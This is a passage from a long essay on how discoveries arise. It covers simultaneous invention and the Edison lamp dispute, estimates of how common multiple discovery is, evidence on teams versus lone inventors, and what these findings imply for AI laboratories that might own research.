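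An institution can still deserve credit for paying somebody and leaving them alone, because it chose to spend the money. Universities support thousands of mathematicians who will never prove anything as famous as Wiles's proof, and nobody could have said in 1986 who would. A private income could also have paid Wiles's bills, but it would not have given him a colleague able to spot the faulty step or a former student able to help repair it. Working in isolation, he might have gone on believing the first version. How far this generalises is uncertain, because these four examples were selected by fame. The best evidence for Galbraith would be discoveries that large groups made without a star, but those tend not to have a name that people remember.

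### Who would own a country of geniuses

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote about a future "country of geniuses" in a data centre, meaning AI systems that could do research at the level of Nobel laureates in many fields at once. He expected them to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five or ten. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* (2026), cpwalker's essay on the economics of discovery, reports that Amodei said in February 2026 he was 90% confident of seeing such systems within ten years.

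The phrase describes ability, but a data centre also has an owner, who decides which problems the systems work on, sees the answers first and can keep them secret. This would be Galbraith's organisation with software in place of the specialists. It would also remove the best defence individuals have had against control by their funders, which is that they can think and work in private. Hubbard could not stop Bell thinking about speech, and Wiles could work alone at home. A company's agents have no private time, and the company can read their working, so paying for research would be almost the same as directing it.

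That applies to the agents a company runs for itself. But a customer who rents a model chooses the problem and, under the usual terms, owns the result. If several firms have models of similar strength, no single firm owns discovery in general either.

The essay by cpwalker raises a different doubt, about whether intelligence is the scarce ingredient. It draws on Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Mokyr argued that the Industrial Revolution kept going, when earlier bursts of invention had died out, because people who understood why things worked began to exchange letters with people who knew how to make them. The potter Josiah Wedgwood corresponded with the chemist Antoine Lavoisier about glazes and kilns. Such exchanges helped makers improve their work and gave theorists new problems to explain.

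According to cpwalker, AI makes the first half of this exchange very easy, since an engineer can now get the relevant theory in minutes, but nothing similar gets engineers' unexpected findings back to researchers. In 2020, engineers at a Toyota laboratory found that their solid-state batteries were cracking because of tiny pores that existing theory had not predicted, and academics at Vanderbilt University revised the theory to account for them. That took a deliberate arrangement between a company, a university and a national laboratory. Most firms keep their failures to themselves, so those failures are missing from the data of a model trained on published papers.

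The essay also cites Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, who found that scientists using AI methods publish about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics under study shrinks by 4.6%. The contraction is small, and energetic researchers may simply adopt AI sooner. A stronger argument is that when anyone can produce a polished grant proposal, reviewers fall back on who is applying, what data they hold and whether they can run the experiment, which favours established institutions.

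Part of the argument is out of date. In early 2026 cpwalker judged that AI was unlikely to automate the deepest kinds of science soon, partly because only 6.5% of a DeepMind system's 200 solutions to mathematical problems were meaningfully correct. Later models have done far better, at least in mathematics. The claim about feedback holds up better, because even a more capable model has no information about a cracked battery that nobody has reported.

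The firms with the data centres will not necessarily lead, because Mokyr's institutions were open networks. The closest modern example in the essay is the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 220,000 protein structures from industry and universities. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its protein-structure program, largely on that archive, so one of the best-known achievements of a corporate AI laboratory depended on decades of other people's shared work. MELLODDY falls between open and closed research. In that project, ten drug companies improved their predictive models using 2.6 billion confidential data points without showing the data to one another. A laboratory that owned both the models and the instruments could run the whole exchange between theory and experiment itself, and would have little commercial reason to publish the failures that researchers elsewhere most need to see.

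## The case that discoveries come when the time is ripe

Josiah Wedgwood's letters to Antoine Lavoisier added to a common stock of knowledge. Some scholars think discoveries depend mostly on this stock, and that it matters little which person or organisation uses it.

The American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas made the best-known early case for this view in their 1922 article "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Ogburn argued that the growing number of inventions can't come from a growing supply of genius, because human biology changes extremely slowly, while culture, in which he included tools and scientific ideas, changes fast and accumulates. The psychologist Floyd Allport, examining the theory in 1924 in *Social Change*, summed it up by calling the existing culture the "mother of invention",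 which makes inventions inevitable as well as possible.

Ogburn's argument explains why invention speeds up better than it explains who invents. If only one person in a million could have taken a particular step, a larger and better-educated population would contain more such people, with no change in biology.

Robert Merton, who had collected 261 multiples by 1961, went further. In a passage that the University of Turku page reproduces, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so singletons, rather than multiples, need a special explanation. Part of his evidence was that Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century natural philosopher, left many discoveries unpublished, and other people made them again without knowing about his work.

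According to the historian of science John Hedley Brooke, Merton also took scientists' concern for priority as a sign that singletons are really forestalled multiples, discoveries others would have made if someone hadn't got there first. Researchers would have little reason to rush into print if they thought nobody else was close to the same result. Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biography calls a scientist indifferent to priority, a priority dispute usually turns up not many pages later. The surgeon William Halsted's biographer, for example, calls him "overmodest about his work", then some twenty pages later quotes him complaining that he had anticipated a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years.

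This is good evidence that scientists believe they have rivals, but weaker evidence that they actually have them. The theory is also hard to test in this form, because it treats a discovery made by two people as a multiple and a discovery made by only one as a multiple that somebody cut short. The only evidence against it would be a discovery that went unmade for a very long time after the person who would have made it failed to, and nobody can observe that.

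Merton was more careful about inevitability than his slogan suggests. He wrote in 1963 that discoveries are inevitable only under "poorly identified conditions". The conditions are poorly identified because historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed. If five teams work independently and each has a 30% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. A funding agency that pays only one team, to avoid duplication, cuts the chance to 30%. Merton used this kind of reasoning to defend what administrators call wasteful duplication. He added that a second discovery is often useful even when the first came years earlier, since scientists may have overlooked the first one.

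The writer Kevin Kelly goes much further in *Progression of the Inevitable*, claiming that if history ran again, the same inventions would appear in roughly the same order. He points to trends such as Moore's law, which have held steady despite attempts to shift them, and to ancient societies on different continents that developed technologies in a similar sequence. But Kelly limits his claim to "abstracted" inventions. Farming is probably close to inevitable, but that doesn't mean any particular plough is.

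### Why several people reach the same idea

Mark Lemley made the fullest modern case for ripeness in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Michigan Law Review, 2012). He gives several reasons why inventors so often make the same invention at about the same time. Many of them respond to the same demand. A sudden change in supply, such as much cheaper batteries, makes the same products feasible for everyone. Most inventions are also small steps that can't be taken until earlier ones have been. Finally, only certain solutions are physically possible, and inventors who read the same literature know about the same ones.

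The telegraph fits this pattern well. The difficulty was sending a signal a long way, and the solution used the powerful electromagnets developed by the physicist Joseph Henry, whose work Samuel Morse knew. The Supreme Court found that Morse and three rivals in Europe had invented telegraphs so close together in time that none could have learned from the others. The steamboat also had several inventors, at least eight, some of whom held patents from different American states.

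If Lemley is right that near-simultaneous invention is normal, the usual justification for patents is doubtful, because a patent is supposed to reward an invention that others would not have made. He suggested another justification, that patents start races in which the fear of losing speeds inventors up.

### The dispute over Edison's lamp

Lemley's most contested example is the light bulb. In a 2011 draft, he wrote that Thomas Edison did not invent it "in any meaningful sense". William Sawyer and Albon Man already had a patent on an incandescent lamp, in which an electric current heats a poor conductor until it glows. Joseph Swan had one in England. By Lemley's account, Edison found a species of bamboo that worked better than Sawyer and Man's carbonised paper, and made and sold his lamps better than anyone else.

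John Howells, who taught at a Danish business school, and Ron Katznelson, who ran a technology company in California, sharply criticized Lemley on the patent-law website IPWatchdog in September 2011. They pointed out that he had cited an 1895 Supreme Court case about Sawyer and Man's patent without reporting that the Court found the patent invalid. Sawyer and Man's lamps also lasted only a few hours, about a hundredth as long as Edison's. Howells and Katznelson concluded that nobody else had made Edison's invention at about the same time.

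In *Lemley Responds*, Lemley replied that he had described 33 inventions and his critics had examined only four. He said they had also ignored Swan's competing bulb, and that he had never claimed Edison contributed nothing, only that Edison took an incremental step while many others were working on the same thing. In their rebuttal, also on IPWatchdog, Howells and Katznelson said they had found serious errors in all four cases they examined, so nobody should trust the other 29.

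People who set out to refute an article don't choose their examples at random, so the errors in these four cases are much weaker evidence about the others, such as the telegraph or the steamboat, than errors in a random sample would be. A random sample would have made the argument strong, because if ten of the 33 cases had been flawed, the chance of drawing four flawed ones in a row would be only about 0.5%.

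The critics were largely right about Edison, and Lemley changed his text. The published version credits the bamboo with a higher electrical resistance and calls this "a useful contribution", but adds that Edison rushed to file his patent to beat known competitors. The patent-law blog IPBiz's *More on "myths" surrounding simultaneous independent invention* (2017) objected that this was still wrong, because Edison's patent does not mention bamboo and he hadn't yet discovered how well it worked when he applied. His contribution was the high-resistance filament itself. Some scholars still sided with Lemley. IPBiz's *More on the Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2016) reports that Lea Shaver's 2012 history of the light bulb supported him against Howells and Katznelson.

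The court records are more useful here than either side's summary, and Katznelson and Howells examine them in detail in *Inventing-around Edison's incandescent lamp patent* (2012). A federal judge who upheld Edison's patent in 1891 accepted that heating carbon in a vacuum was not new. Lamps of that general kind dated back to 1845. The judge held that the new discovery was a threadlike carbon filament that had very high resistance and stayed stable in a nearly perfect vacuum. Sawyer was not close to finding this, since a few years after Edison's patent he still insisted that the carbon should be short and thick, with as little resistance as possible.

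Swan is a harder case for Lemley's critics. The lamp he showed in Newcastle in the winter of 1878–79 used a thick carbon rod of low resistance, so it was not Edison's lamp either. But he took out further lamp patents in 1880, and the two men's British businesses merged. When the joint company sued a rival in 1884, it relied on three patents, only one of them Edison's. In 1892 a British trade journal named the patents that blocked competitors, and they belonged to Sawyer and Swan. Sawyer's covered "flashing", a treatment that improved the filament. These details, from Katznelson and Howells, support Lemley's broader point, since the lamp British customers bought combined the work of several inventors.

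### What counts as the same invention

Much of this dispute is about how specifically to define an invention. If Edison's invention was a lamp that glows when current heats a piece of carbon, others made it decades before him. If it was a lamp with a thread-like, high-resistance carbon filament in a nearly perfect vacuum, he was first, and Swan followed soon after. If it is defined by the exact wording of his patent claims, nobody else invented it.

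Howells and Katznelson wanted to count inventions by their patent claims, because the law draws the boundaries of claims precisely. They objected that Lemley's sources counted the theory of evolution and the discovery of oxygen, which nobody could have patented. The objection is fair when the subject is patent policy, but claims are a poor measure of how often people have the same idea. The law requires each patent to differ from what came before, so lawyers write claims to be distinct, and counting them produces singletons almost automatically. Very loose descriptions produce multiples just as reliably, because somebody has nearly always tried something similar.

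To judge an inventor's counterfactual impact, it makes sense to ask whether a rival's version would have done the same job. Edison's lighting system needed lamps that ran on small currents and lasted. Swan's later lamps probably meet that standard, though Sawyer and Man's lamp doesn't. Edison may therefore have brought practical electric lighting forward by one year or several. A more exact estimate is difficult because Swan could have read about Edison's lamp by the time he made his later ones.

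The telephone is a better example for the ripe-time view. Bell's patent covered any device that sends sound by making an electric current vary in the same pattern as the sound waves. Gray's caveat described a way to do the same thing, and Edison had been experimenting with varying the current too. The Supreme Court upheld Bell's patent in 1888. Three of the seven justices dissented, crediting yet another claimant, a mechanic named Daniel Drawbaugh.

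"At about the same time" also needs a definition. Lemley counted the corset as a multiple, but IPBiz notes that Samuel Barnes made his in 1855, and the lawsuits against similar designs date from about 1870. Lemley also described the Wright brothers and Glenn Curtiss as racing to fly. According to Howells and Katznelson, Curtiss first approached aviation in May 1906, more than two years after the Wrights had flown, when he tried to sell them an engine. Classifying such cases as multiples or singletons leaves out the length of the gap, which is the useful information.

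### From lists to rates

Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 multiples can't show what share of inventions are multiples, because it leaves out inventions with only one inventor. Those 148 would be most of 200 inventions but a negligible share of two million. Lemley nevertheless cites the list as evidence that inventors rarely have an idea that others are not also developing.

*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects several studies that measure how often it happens out of a known total. The oldest is a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians, which the sociologist Warren Hagstrom reported in 1974. About 63% said they had been "anticipated", meaning someone else had published their result first, at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project,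 and the risk is steady throughout, the chance of being anticipated over a whole project is about 2.5%.

Hagstrom relied on what scientists told him, but Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used records. Biologists who work out the shape of a protein normally deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank before they publish, and it stays confidential until then. The deposits let Hill and Stein see when two teams had separately finished work on closely related proteins. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9% of proteins. That is close to Hagstrom's figure, which is reassuring because the two studies used different methods and covered different periods. Structural biology favours multiples, because everybody can see which proteins nobody has solved.

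Painter and colleagues searched papers in evolutionary medicine, a small field that borrows many ideas from elsewhere. In papers from 2007 to 2011, they found 3,488 new technical words that later papers also used. Of these, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. The true rate of independent discovery must be lower, since one author can use a new word in two papers. Clancy guesses the rate is about 2–3% here too.

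Michaël Bikard searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for pairs that later authors habitually cite together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 such "paper twins". Bikard told INSEAD Knowledge that his method relies on researchers' willingness to share credit between teams that make a discovery at the same time, and journals often print the two papers side by side. The twins were a tiny share of PubMed's 29.3 million papers, but Bikard's software could detect a pair only if it met strict conditions, including at least five citations for each paper. If one in ten papers met those conditions, there would be about 0.4 twin pairs per 100 eligible papers, and if one in a hundred did, there would be about four. His data are therefore useful for studying twins but a poor guide to how common they are.

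The lowest estimate comes from patents. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to whoever invented first, even if somebody else applied sooner. When two parties claimed the same invention, the Patent Office decided between them in a proceeding called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds gathered all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy generously counted every decision as a real multiple and divided the total by the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the matching years, which gives 0.02%.

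The 0.02% figure from patent interference statistics is best read as a lower bound on how often simultaneous invention happens. An interference requires both inventors to finish, pay for an application and claim the same thing, and the patent office has to notice the overlap. A company that hears a rival is ahead may drop the project. Howells and Katznelson nonetheless treated the statistics as definitive proof that simultaneous invention is very rare, and complained that Lemley never answered the point.

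Clancy also made a rough estimate of how often patented inventions are later reinvented. About 14% of American patents issued between 1999 and 2007 were used to reject a later application because the invention was no longer new. Many of those applicants would have narrowed their claims and got a patent anyway. Adjusting for this, Clancy estimated that no more than about 8% of patented inventions are reinvented over a decade, or 0.8% a year. He puts little weight on the estimate because some of the rejected applicants were copying, and an unknown number of honest reinventors searched the records first and never applied.

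All these studies cover ordinary papers and patents. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) instead counts multiples among the most important inventions. Potter took a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions, kept those between 1800 and 1970, and read up on the history of each. Of about 190 inventions, 105 (55%) had some kind of multiple effort behind them. In 72 cases (38%), more than one effort succeeded or nearly did.

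The gap between 55% and 38% comes from Potter's generous definition, which counted an earlier description of an idea if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Laboratories filed for its own. He probably never built one, and almost certainly couldn't have with the materials of the time. The transistor therefore counts as a multiple in Potter's wider total, but having the idea early seems to have been of little use until the materials were ready.

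Potter also counted serious attempts that failed. Wilhelm Ostwald, for example, tried to make ammonia with high pressure and a metal catalyst, the approach that Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later got to work. The stricter total of 72 includes the jet engine, which Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed separately, and stainless steel, which seven men in four countries discovered without knowing of one another.

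Potter tried to leave out copies. Thomas Hancock, for example, worked out how to vulcanise rubber, which makes it tough and elastic, but apparently only after he obtained a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Independence is often impossible to establish, and Potter usually believed historians who called two efforts independent, which probably inflates his figures somewhat. He probably also missed some multiples, since beaten rivals often leave no record. The rate of multiples was about the same for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions, and it changed little over the period, although successful multiples may have become less common in the twentieth century.

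### Twenty years without a discoverer

Clancy uses a simple calculation to connect the rate of simultaneous discovery to counterfactual impact, which the rate does not measure directly. Suppose a scientist drops a promising idea, and the chance that somebody else finds and publishes it is the same each year, p. The chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is (1 − p)^20.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery (p) | Chance that nobody finds the idea in 20 years | Years until discovery is as likely as not |
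|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 85% | 86 |
| 2% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 |

At the 2–3% rates Clancy found for ordinary papers, an abandoned idea is more likely than not to stay undiscovered for two decades. He thinks even this is on the optimistic side, because it assumes that a project takes one year. If a project takes two, the 2–3% chance of discovery covers two years, and the chance that the idea stays undiscovered for two decades rises to 74–82%.

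The assumption that p stays constant is doubtful. Clancy notes that it might rise as related knowledge accumulates, or fall as researchers move on. The original scientist's presence may also lower p, since people avoid problems that a strong group is already working on and might start working on them if that group stopped. So 54% or 67% is a rough guide, but p would have to rise a great deal before most ordinary papers had a quick replacement.

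These figures differ so much from Potter's because the two men counted different things. Clancy's 2–3% is an average over all published work, most of which has little influence, and important ideas are too few to move the average much. If 99 ideas in every 100 have a yearly chance of 2% and the other one has a chance of 40%, the average is only 2.4%.

Potter's 38% is also not a yearly rate, because his inventors could be several years apart. If p is 10%, the chance that somebody else makes the same invention within five years is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. So if his inventors were typically about five years apart, a yearly rate of about 10% for major inventions would fit his result quite well. Clancy used 10% as an example for an important idea, and at that rate only 12% of ideas would still be undiscovered after 20 years.

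There is direct evidence that important ideas attract more discoverers. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would earn, using only facts that scientists could have known before they started, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Many more teams worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations. The most popular group of related proteins drew nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that several teams solved earned an average of 26 citations in the next five years, compared with 17 for the others. In Hagstrom's data, scientists whose work attracted more citations were also more likely to report that somebody had anticipated them.

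Clancy concludes that if one group of researchers had never existed, the world would still have most of the big results that everybody could see coming, but it would be missing a great many small ones.

### Ideas that look important only afterwards

Clancy thinks progress is most fragile for ideas that turn out to matter a great deal though nobody expected them to. An idea attracts many researchers only if they can see its value beforehand. If its value becomes clear only later, p may be 1% or 2%, as for any obscure paper, but losing it would do as much harm as losing a famous one. Lemley similarly observed that, in the history of technology, true singletons often began with an accident or a mistake in an experiment. Two laboratories are much less likely to make the same useful mistake than to share a goal.

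Potter offers some evidence against this worry. His list includes inventions that people wanted at the time, such as a mine lamp that would not set off explosions, and others whose importance emerged later, such as electrical induction, the effect that makes generators possible. The rate of multiples was high over the whole list, so he suspects there is little risk of missing the unexpected ones.

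Potter himself calls this weak evidence, because he did not count the two groups separately, and they could differ widely. If a fifth of the inventions on his list looked unimportant at first and none of those were multiples, the overall figure would still be 55% as long as 69% of the others were. Potter's list of 190, like any other history of invention, also includes only inventions that somebody made. A valuable idea with a 1% chance of being discovered each year would be missing if nobody had found it yet.

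A better test would separate two groups of scientists for decades and then compare what each had found. Wars have come close to this. After 1914, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that scientists gave to the other side's work fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that they grew less alike with each year of the war. The two groups had begun to work on different things rather than making the same discoveries in parallel, though some of the difference may reflect what their governments needed.

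The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran, who studied what happened to American mathematicians when the Soviet Union collapsed, describe how far Soviet and American mathematics had drifted apart. Andrei Kolmogorov began developing important results in probability in the 1930s and built a school at Moscow State University that attracted brilliant students for four decades. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, solved a famous problem on David Hilbert's list and opened up a new field, symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than you would expect from the size of their profession.

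Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the New York Times in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for 20 years and that he had asked everyone in America who might have known how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems, and one of them helped him.

This counts against the view that the state of knowledge alone decides what people discover. Both countries had excellent mathematicians and access to much of the older literature. The difference came largely from one man's interests and from the institution that let him train successors. Kolmogorov's school had built up its own stock of knowledge, so a defender of Ogburn could reply that the two countries were no longer starting from the same place. But that stock of knowledge depends on who happened to add to it.

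Other evidence suggests that Soviet and American research differed mostly in the less important ideas. American citations to Soviet papers rose sharply once the isolation ended, but the total number of papers and the citations to them changed little. The most important Soviet ideas may have reached the West earlier, or Americans may have found them independently. Clancy proposes checking which of the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that never left the country had an American counterpart, a test that would give much better evidence than an anecdote from Harvard.

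### What ripeness predicts for AI

If the ripe-time view is right about important and visible problems, whether a lone inventor, a university or an AI laboratory gets there first has little effect on which of them are solved. A leader that stops work delays the result only by about the length of its lead. AI could also make obscure ideas less likely to go undiscovered. Suppose one group has a 2% chance each year of finding such an idea, and AI raises the number of groups able to work on it to ten. The yearly chance that someone finds it rises to 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, and the chance that it goes undiscovered for 20 years falls from 67% to under 2%.

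This calculation assumes that the newcomers search independently. If they all take advice from the same few models, the extra effort may go to problems that many people already work on, and ideas that nobody expects to matter would stay as fragile as before.

Merton's condition about the number of investigators also applies here: a discovery is inevitable only if enough people are capable of making it. If one laboratory had an unreleased model that could do something no other model could, that laboratory would be the only investigator for as long as its lead lasted. The ripe-time view therefore predicts short delays only if rival laboratories stay close in capability, and we can't tell from historical rates of multiple discovery whether they will.

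Who is in the lead can also affect who gets credit for a discovery and who controls it. Either Bell or Gray could have introduced a telephone, but the courts gave Bell's company the right to exclude everyone else. Researchers disagree about how much such control slows progress. Lemley wrote that the Wright brothers' lawsuits delayed better aeroplanes by more than a decade, while Howells and Katznelson denied that the Wrights' patent ever held Curtiss back.

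Katznelson and Howells have better data on the lamp. During the 41 months between the ruling for Edison's patent in 1891 and its expiry, inventors applied for 72 lamp patents, compared with 20 in the next 41 months. General Electric, which owned Edison's patent, did not gain market share, and lamp prices fell faster than at any other time. Both men are strong defenders of patents, and many of the 72 were attempts to get around Edison's claims rather than to make a better lamp. Even so, a legal monopoly on a very important invention left competitors a good deal of room.

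A company could control an AI discovery more tightly by keeping the method secret instead of publishing it in a patent that rivals can work around. But secrecy is a weak defence if the discovery is ripe, because rivals can find it on their own. Secrecy works best for an idea that nobody else is looking for. In that case, the company's choice of what to study and whether to tell anyone could change what the world knows for decades.

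## Whether teams or lone inventors produce more breakthroughs

The rate of simultaneous discovery gives some idea of how easily the world could replace a discoverer, but not of whether teams or lone inventors are more likely to make breakthroughs. To study that, researchers count the names on millions of patents and papers and check how often later work cites each one.

### How American invention became teamwork

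In 1885 the head of the patent department at American Bell, the telephone company, told his managers that it would never pay to keep "an establishment of professional inventors". Forty years later its successor, AT&T, opened Bell Laboratories. Other large American firms were also setting up similar laboratories.

Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024), in *Inventing Modern Invention*, traced the change using about 1.6 million American patents. They digitised half a million pages of patent yearbooks, then matched inventors to census records and patent owners to surveys of industrial research laboratories. This let them distinguish patents owned by firms with a laboratory, patents owned by other firms, and "standalone" patents owned by the inventors themselves or other individuals.

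The share of patents with more than one inventor was level or slightly falling until about 1920, then rose abruptly and kept rising for the rest of the century. Almost all of the increase up to 1945 came from firms, especially those with laboratories, which accounted for more than 40% of team patents by the 1940s. Teams' share of standalone patents barely changed.

The burden of knowledge doesn't seem to explain teamwork by itself. If inventors needed colleagues only because there was more to know, independents should have started teaming up in the 1920s too, but they didn't. Perhaps the inventors who most needed colleagues took jobs at firms, and those who stayed independent worked on problems that suited one person.

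The teams also changed. In the nineteenth century they were often relatives, or pairs such as a machinist and a factory operative. After 1920 a typical pair was an electrical and a mechanical engineer, or a chemist and a chemical engineer. By the 1940s engineers made up only 0.7% of the labour force but accounted for a quarter of patents. The First World War probably hastened these changes, because it cut off supplies of German dyes and chemicals and made American firms keen to copy the German company laboratory. Hartog and colleagues don't commit to a cause.

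Patents from 1856 to 1945 rarely cite earlier ones, so citations can't identify the important inventions. Hartog and colleagues looked instead for patents that combined technology classes no earlier patent had combined. About 5.4% contained such a combination. Patents by teams at firms with laboratories were 3.3 percentage points more likely to contain one than patents by lone, unaffiliated inventors who weren't engineers. Patents by teams without a firm were no more likely to contain one than patents by those lone inventors, which suggests that the organisation mattered more than the number of inventors. A new combination can be worthless, but patents that other researchers had identified as breakthroughs, by comparing their wording with earlier and later patents, were 84% more likely to contain one.

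Hartog and colleagues found that between the wars, corporate laboratories tended to make the radical inventions and individuals to refine them, the reverse of what people often assume. The novelty advantage of firm teams shrank after 1945, and by the last quarter of the century they were doing worse than standalone teams. In Complexity Science Hub's *Industrial Research Labs Were Invented in Europe*, Hartog's co-author Frank Neffke likens the AI laboratories of Google and Meta to the great corporate laboratories of the past. He may be right, but the earlier laboratories' decline is a reason not to assume that the AI laboratories will stay inventive.

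Patent records are only a rough guide to how people worked. Many nineteenth-century inventors sold patents to firms that had never employed them, and some solo patents surely left out a contributor. The surveys also missed some laboratories, which probably makes the difference between firms with laboratories and those without look smaller than it was.

### Fifty years of papers

Scientists moved towards teamwork as decisively as inventors did. In 2007 Benjamin Jones, who had proposed the burden of knowledge, and two colleagues at Northwestern University analysed 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Costly equipment cannot be the main reason, because the share of social science papers written by teams rose from 17.5% to 51.5% over the same period. Even in mathematics, which needs little equipment, the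 share rose from 19% to 57%. The arts and humanities were the only area where single authors still wrote more than 90% of papers.

Team papers also earned more citations. In science and engineering, they averaged 1.7 times as many as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. The growing size of teams may not fully explain this increase, because the advantage of two-author papers also grew, from 1.3 times as many citations as solo papers in the 1950s to 1.74 times as many in the 1990s.

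Breakthroughs have more to do with the most cited work than with the average, and in science the advantage there has shifted from solo authors to teams. In the 1950s a solo paper was more likely than a team paper to receive no citations, but it was also more likely to be among the most cited of its time. By about 2000 a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations. In the patent data, which begin in 1975, lone inventors were never more likely than teams to produce the most cited patents.

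Some of the gap may reflect the number of authors rather than the quality of the work. Several authors can cite their own paper more often than one can, and they know more people who might cite it. Jones and his colleagues removed all self-citations, which cut the teams' advantage by only about 5–10%, but they had no comparable way to remove citations from friends and former students.

### Why collaboration might help

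One can defend the lone inventor by accepting that teams do better on average but arguing that individuals vary more, producing more failures and more breakthroughs because nobody talks them out of strange ideas. The solo scientists of the 1950s fitted that pattern. In *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, Singh and Fleming (2010) pointed out that earlier research had assumed that anything that raised the chance of a breakthrough would also raise the chance of failure. They thought collaboration might make breakthroughs more likely and failures less likely.

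"Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs: Myth or Reality?" (Singh and Fleming, 2010) analysed more than half a million patents, measuring success by later citations and counting the most heavily cited patents as breakthroughs. People working alone were less likely to produce breakthroughs and more likely to produce very poor patents, especially if they did not belong to an organisation.

Teams could get such a result just by earning a few extra citations on every patent, which would push more of their patents over any threshold a researcher chose. To check, Singh and Fleming used quantile regression, which estimates the effect of collaboration separately for the least cited, middling and most cited patents. The effect varied across these levels, so collaboration changes the shape of the citation distribution as well as its average.

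"Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs" (Singh and Fleming, 2010) attributes the shortage of very poor team patents to better selection, because colleagues reject bad ideas before anyone spends money on them. If an inventor notices half of the fatal flaws in their own ideas and a colleague independently notices half, only a quarter of the flaws go undetected.

One explanation for teams' advantage in producing breakthroughs is that they can combine more knowledge. Someone who knows ten technologies can pair them in 45 ways. Two people who each know a different ten can pair them in 190 ways, and neither could have made 100 of those pairs alone. If both know the same ten, they still have only 45 pairs, so by this explanation a second person with the same knowledge adds nothing.

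Singh and Fleming then measured how varied the team members' technical experience was and how many people outside the team they had worked with. These two factors explained part, but not all, of collaboration's effect on very good and very bad outcomes. Compared with outside contacts, varied experience did much more to prevent poor patents than to produce breakthroughs. This is a little surprising, since the recombination argument suggests that varied knowledge should matter most for breakthroughs. Perhaps engineers from other fields help mainly by seeing why an idea won't work.

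The rest could come from other benefits of teamwork, such as more hours of work, or from no benefit at all, if inventors mostly invite colleagues to join ideas that already look good.

It matters that Singh and Fleming treated affiliation separately, because a single name on a patent reveals little about how the inventor worked. The 1915 patent on the Coca-Cola bottle names only Alexander Samuelson. He was a supervisor at the Root Glass Company in Indiana, which was competing for Coca-Cola's business, and historians usually credit the drawing to a colleague, Earl Dean. Samuelson would be classed as a lone inventor if we counted names, and Root Glass would get the credit if we counted institutions, but Dean's contribution would be missed either way.

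### When working alone is no handicap

Teams have to divide the work, and some work is hard to divide. Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, argued that researchers had undervalued lone inventors by ignoring this. They studied 1,603,970 American utility patents, which protect how something works, and 198,265 design patents, which protect how it looks, all filed between 1985 and 2009. They counted a patent as a breakthrough if its citations put it in the top 5% of its product class.

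The study compared each lead inventor's solo patents with the same person's team patents, because people who work alone may differ in other ways from people who don't. For utility patents, working alone cut the chance of a breakthrough by 0.8 percentage points. Since about 5% of patents are breakthroughs by definition, this is roughly a sixth of the usual chance. For design patents, the difference slightly favoured working alone but was too small to distinguish from zero.

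Their online supplement repeats the test with other cut-offs. For utility patents, working alone lowered the odds of reaching the top 1% by about 15% and raised the odds of landing in the bottom 5% by about as much, which agrees with Singh and Fleming's results for both the best and worst patents. Lone inventors came out ahead in one check, which used a different method of deciding which patents belonged to the same person. That result is probably a quirk, because its margin of error was about eight times the usual size and all the other checks on utility patents favoured teams.

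Chan, Mihm and Sosa's explanation is that a design works as a whole. Their Harvard Business Review article *When Individuals Are More Innovative Than Teams* (2019) contrasts Dell's personal computers, whose parts different people can develop separately and plug together, with Karl Benz's two-stroke engine, in which every part had to fit all the others. Chan adds in Emory Business' *Innovation* (2020) that people designing a logo together would spend much of their time explaining ideas to one another, whereas one designer can try an idea and drop it without telling anybody.

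Design patents might differ from utility patents for other reasons, for example because a citation means something different in each. The better test is therefore within utility patents. Chan and his colleagues wrote software that read each patent's claims and counted the distinct things they described, as a measure of how many parts the invention could be split into. From the estimates in their supplement, the penalty for working alone, in percentage points, is roughly

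0.8 + 0.6 × ln(number of parts ÷ typical number of parts)

The penalty is about 1.2 points for inventions with twice the typical number of parts, and it disappears for those with a quarter of the typical number. The count is crude, because patent lawyers choose the wording and patents for bigger inventions naturally mention more parts. But the pattern held after controlling for the patent's length and number of claims, and with two other measures of divisibility.

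Their favourite example of a holistic design, the iPhone, is less convincing, because Apple's design patents on it list more than a dozen people, including Steve Jobs. A close-knit group with a strong leader can evidently produce a unified design. The finding is that teams have no average advantage in design, not that they do it badly.

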